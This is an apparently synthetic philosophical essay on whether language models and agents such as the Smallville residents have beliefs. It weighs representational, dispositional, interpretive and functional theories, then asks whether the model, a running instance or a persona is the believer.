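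Someone who defines intelligence by results can reply that the missing ability matters only if the substitute fails on some problems, in which case a test that includes those problems will lower the machine's score. This reply seems right for problem-solving intelligence, but the list is still useful for finding out why a machine fails and which problems to test next.

The equal weights are harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, even though the zero lowers its score by only 10 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition covers many areas but does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions or act autonomously. These are large omissions if the aim is to measure how well a machine can solve unfamiliar problems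 on its own.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways human standards can mislead people who test machines. A tester may conclude that a machine lacks an ability when it failed for an incidental reason, such as a confusing answer format. Or a tester may dismiss a successful method because people do not use it. Rejecting every compensatory strategy would risk the second mistake. But an unfamiliar method can be a shortcut that fails in new situations, so testers still have to find out how widely it works.

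Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a machine to have human abilities, but not to produce them the way humans do. One of its tests is whether a machine can work out what people believe and want, and the machine can pass by answering correctly, however it reaches the answers. So even a definition based closely on human psychology does not require a machine to have beliefs.

### A language agent under four theories of belief

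In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether a machine with a written memory has beliefs. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident combines the language model GPT-3.5 with a file of English sentences. When something happens near a resident, the program adds a description to its file. The model then picks out the important and relevant sentences, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as events occur.

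One resident's file contained the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Suppose its file also contains the sentence "Maria is coming to the party".

On the representational view, this sentence about Maria is a very good candidate for a belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required that beliefs can be true or false, that they help cause behaviour, and that common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires are mostly true of them. If somebody deletes the sentence, the agent may invite Maria again, while its other memories stay the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents think in a language, namely English. The file also comes close to a structured belief system, though the program does not guarantee that the file's sentences are consistent.

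A critic may object that the file is only a diary, and a diary does not believe what someone writes in it. A possible reply draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who in 1998 imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes a museum's address in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he uses the notebook as other people use their memories. But Otto understands what he reads. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for understanding, the comparison fails, because nothing in the Smallville agent understands the file. The critic must then explain what understanding adds, since the agent already uses the sentence to plan the party.

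A dispositional theory identifies a belief with a tendency to behave in certain ways. According to Robert Stalnaker, someone who believes a claim tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the claim and their other beliefs were true. An agent would believe that Maria is coming, for example, if it tended to expect her, count her among the guests and tell others about it. By this standard, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if Maria does not appear. On his view, an agent with the other tendencies but no conscious experiences would be a borderline case.

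Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could probably tell that visiting aliens had beliefs without finding out whether they were conscious. This argument is persuasive if we use "belief" mainly to explain what others do. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could answer that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious.

On an interpretive theory, the agent wants to hold a party because attributing that desire to it explains a long series of conversations that otherwise have little in common. Goldstein and Lederman's definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, requires only successful prediction of this kind. To exclude simple devices such as thermometers, Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a device would. But *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024)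 warns against setting the standard too high, because rabbits and spiders have beliefs without being especially intelligent.

Functional theories define a belief by its role among other states, so whether a machine has beliefs depends on how that role is specified. If the role comes from everyday psychology, the Smallville agent has beliefs, since its designers made the sentences in its file play roughly that role. But psychofunctionalists take the role from the scientific study of human thinking, and they may deny that the agent has beliefs because it works very differently from a brain.

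Of these theories, psychofunctionalism makes resemblance to people matter most. A serious argument for it compares "belief" to "water". People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered what water is, and a liquid that merely looked and tasted the same would not be water. "Belief" may likewise name whatever inner state psychologists discover in people. Block's worry about chauvinism applies here, because the theory could also deny beliefs to an intelligent Martian. Another objection is that some words work differently from "water". Octopus eyes and human eyes evolved separately and differ in structure, but both are eyes because of what they do. Belief seems more like an eye, since we ascribe beliefs to explain what people and animals do, usually without knowing anything about their brains.

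### Taking the words literally

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would ascribe beliefs even to a chatbot without such a file. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They argue that people make sense of a chatbot by ascribing many attitudes to it at once. For example, someone who gets a useful recipe may suppose that the chatbot understood the request, knew the recipe and wanted to help. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers should remove assumptions about people from their theories of language and mind, instead of rejecting machines that do not fit them.

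*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees that traditional theories contain such assumptions, but objects that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a chatbot's intentions to communicate could be. This objection shows that their account is incomplete, but not that chatbots lack beliefs, since a system could have beliefs without intending to communicate them.

Murray Shanahan is more cautious in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He accepts that it is natural to say ChatGPT "knows" someone is a computer scientist, and easier than describing how the model's weights make certain words likely. But he thinks we should be careful about taking such remarks literally. A simple text-based chatbot cannot find out whether a pot is full of water, whereas people can look and change their minds. Shanahan therefore considers what would change if a model could see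 pictures, retrieve web pages or run programs.

His caution applies less to agents that can do these things. The Smallville agent can observe its simulated town and revise its plans, and a robot with a camera could check the pot. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether language models represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. Neither condition requires a human body or brain. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that states that function as beliefs would help AI systems with many problems, and that whether a given system has them is largely an experimental question.

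Such states could be very different from anything in a person's mind. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives the same laser measurements but sees only meaningless clouds of points, while the drone can infer the shapes of nearby objects from them. If the drone uses that information to avoid a wall, it has a state about the wall that guides its action, even if nobody can translate that state exactly into a sentence.

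### Which entity has the beliefs

People who agree that a language model system has beliefs may disagree about which part of it has them. The candidates include the model, the computer that runs it, a single conversation and a character that the model plays. The Smallville residents, for example, all use the same model, but one plans a party that another has never heard of. If the model were the only believer, it would both know and not know about the party.

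The best argument for treating the model as the believer is that it holds the general knowledge every resident relies on, such as the fact that guests need to know when a party starts. This knowledge remains when a conversation ends. The model may be the believer for general facts, but it is a poor candidate for beliefs that differ between residents or conversations.

When we talk to a language model, we are probably not talking to a particular computer, because one machine may process many conversations at once, and a company can move a conversation to another machine without changing the answers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", states that an observer can interpret as beliefs, whether or not they are genuine. If quasi-beliefs explain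 everything the system does, genuine beliefs may add nothing to predictions of how well it will solve a problem, but they might still matter for understanding, consciousness or moral responsibility.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) offer a reason to count a running instance of a language model as the believer. When the model produces a word, it uses stored results from its processing of earlier words. These results link the parts of a conversation somewhat as memory links a person's thoughts. But a user can ask the model to play a detective and then a murderer who lies to the detective, so what the system appears to believe can change within the same conversation.

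Beckmann and Butlin therefore also take seriously two views on which the mind belongs to a persona, a fairly stable character with its own traits. On one view, the persona exists within a single instance. On the other, it belongs to the model and can appear in many conversations. They cite research linking personas to patterns of activity inside models, which supports these views more than a character's name or style alone would.

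However, users can easily mistake a name for a lasting mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes how people in early 2025 came to think they had "awakened" a new being in ChatGPT, often named Nova. The shared name does not show that these users were talking to the same believer. A better test would be to correct one supposed Nova about a fact and see whether the others still agreed with it.

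In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, two copies of a model could reach different beliefs about one patient, which supports attributing beliefs formed during reasoning to the running instance. For the Smallville agent, it is most natural to attribute beliefs to the model and the file together. If someone replaced GPT-3.5 with another model that could read the file, the agent would still expect Maria at the party. If someone erased the file, the agent would lose that belief but could still explain what a party is. How structured the agent's beliefs are also depends on where we locate them, because the sentences in the file are separate, but the facts in the network may not be.
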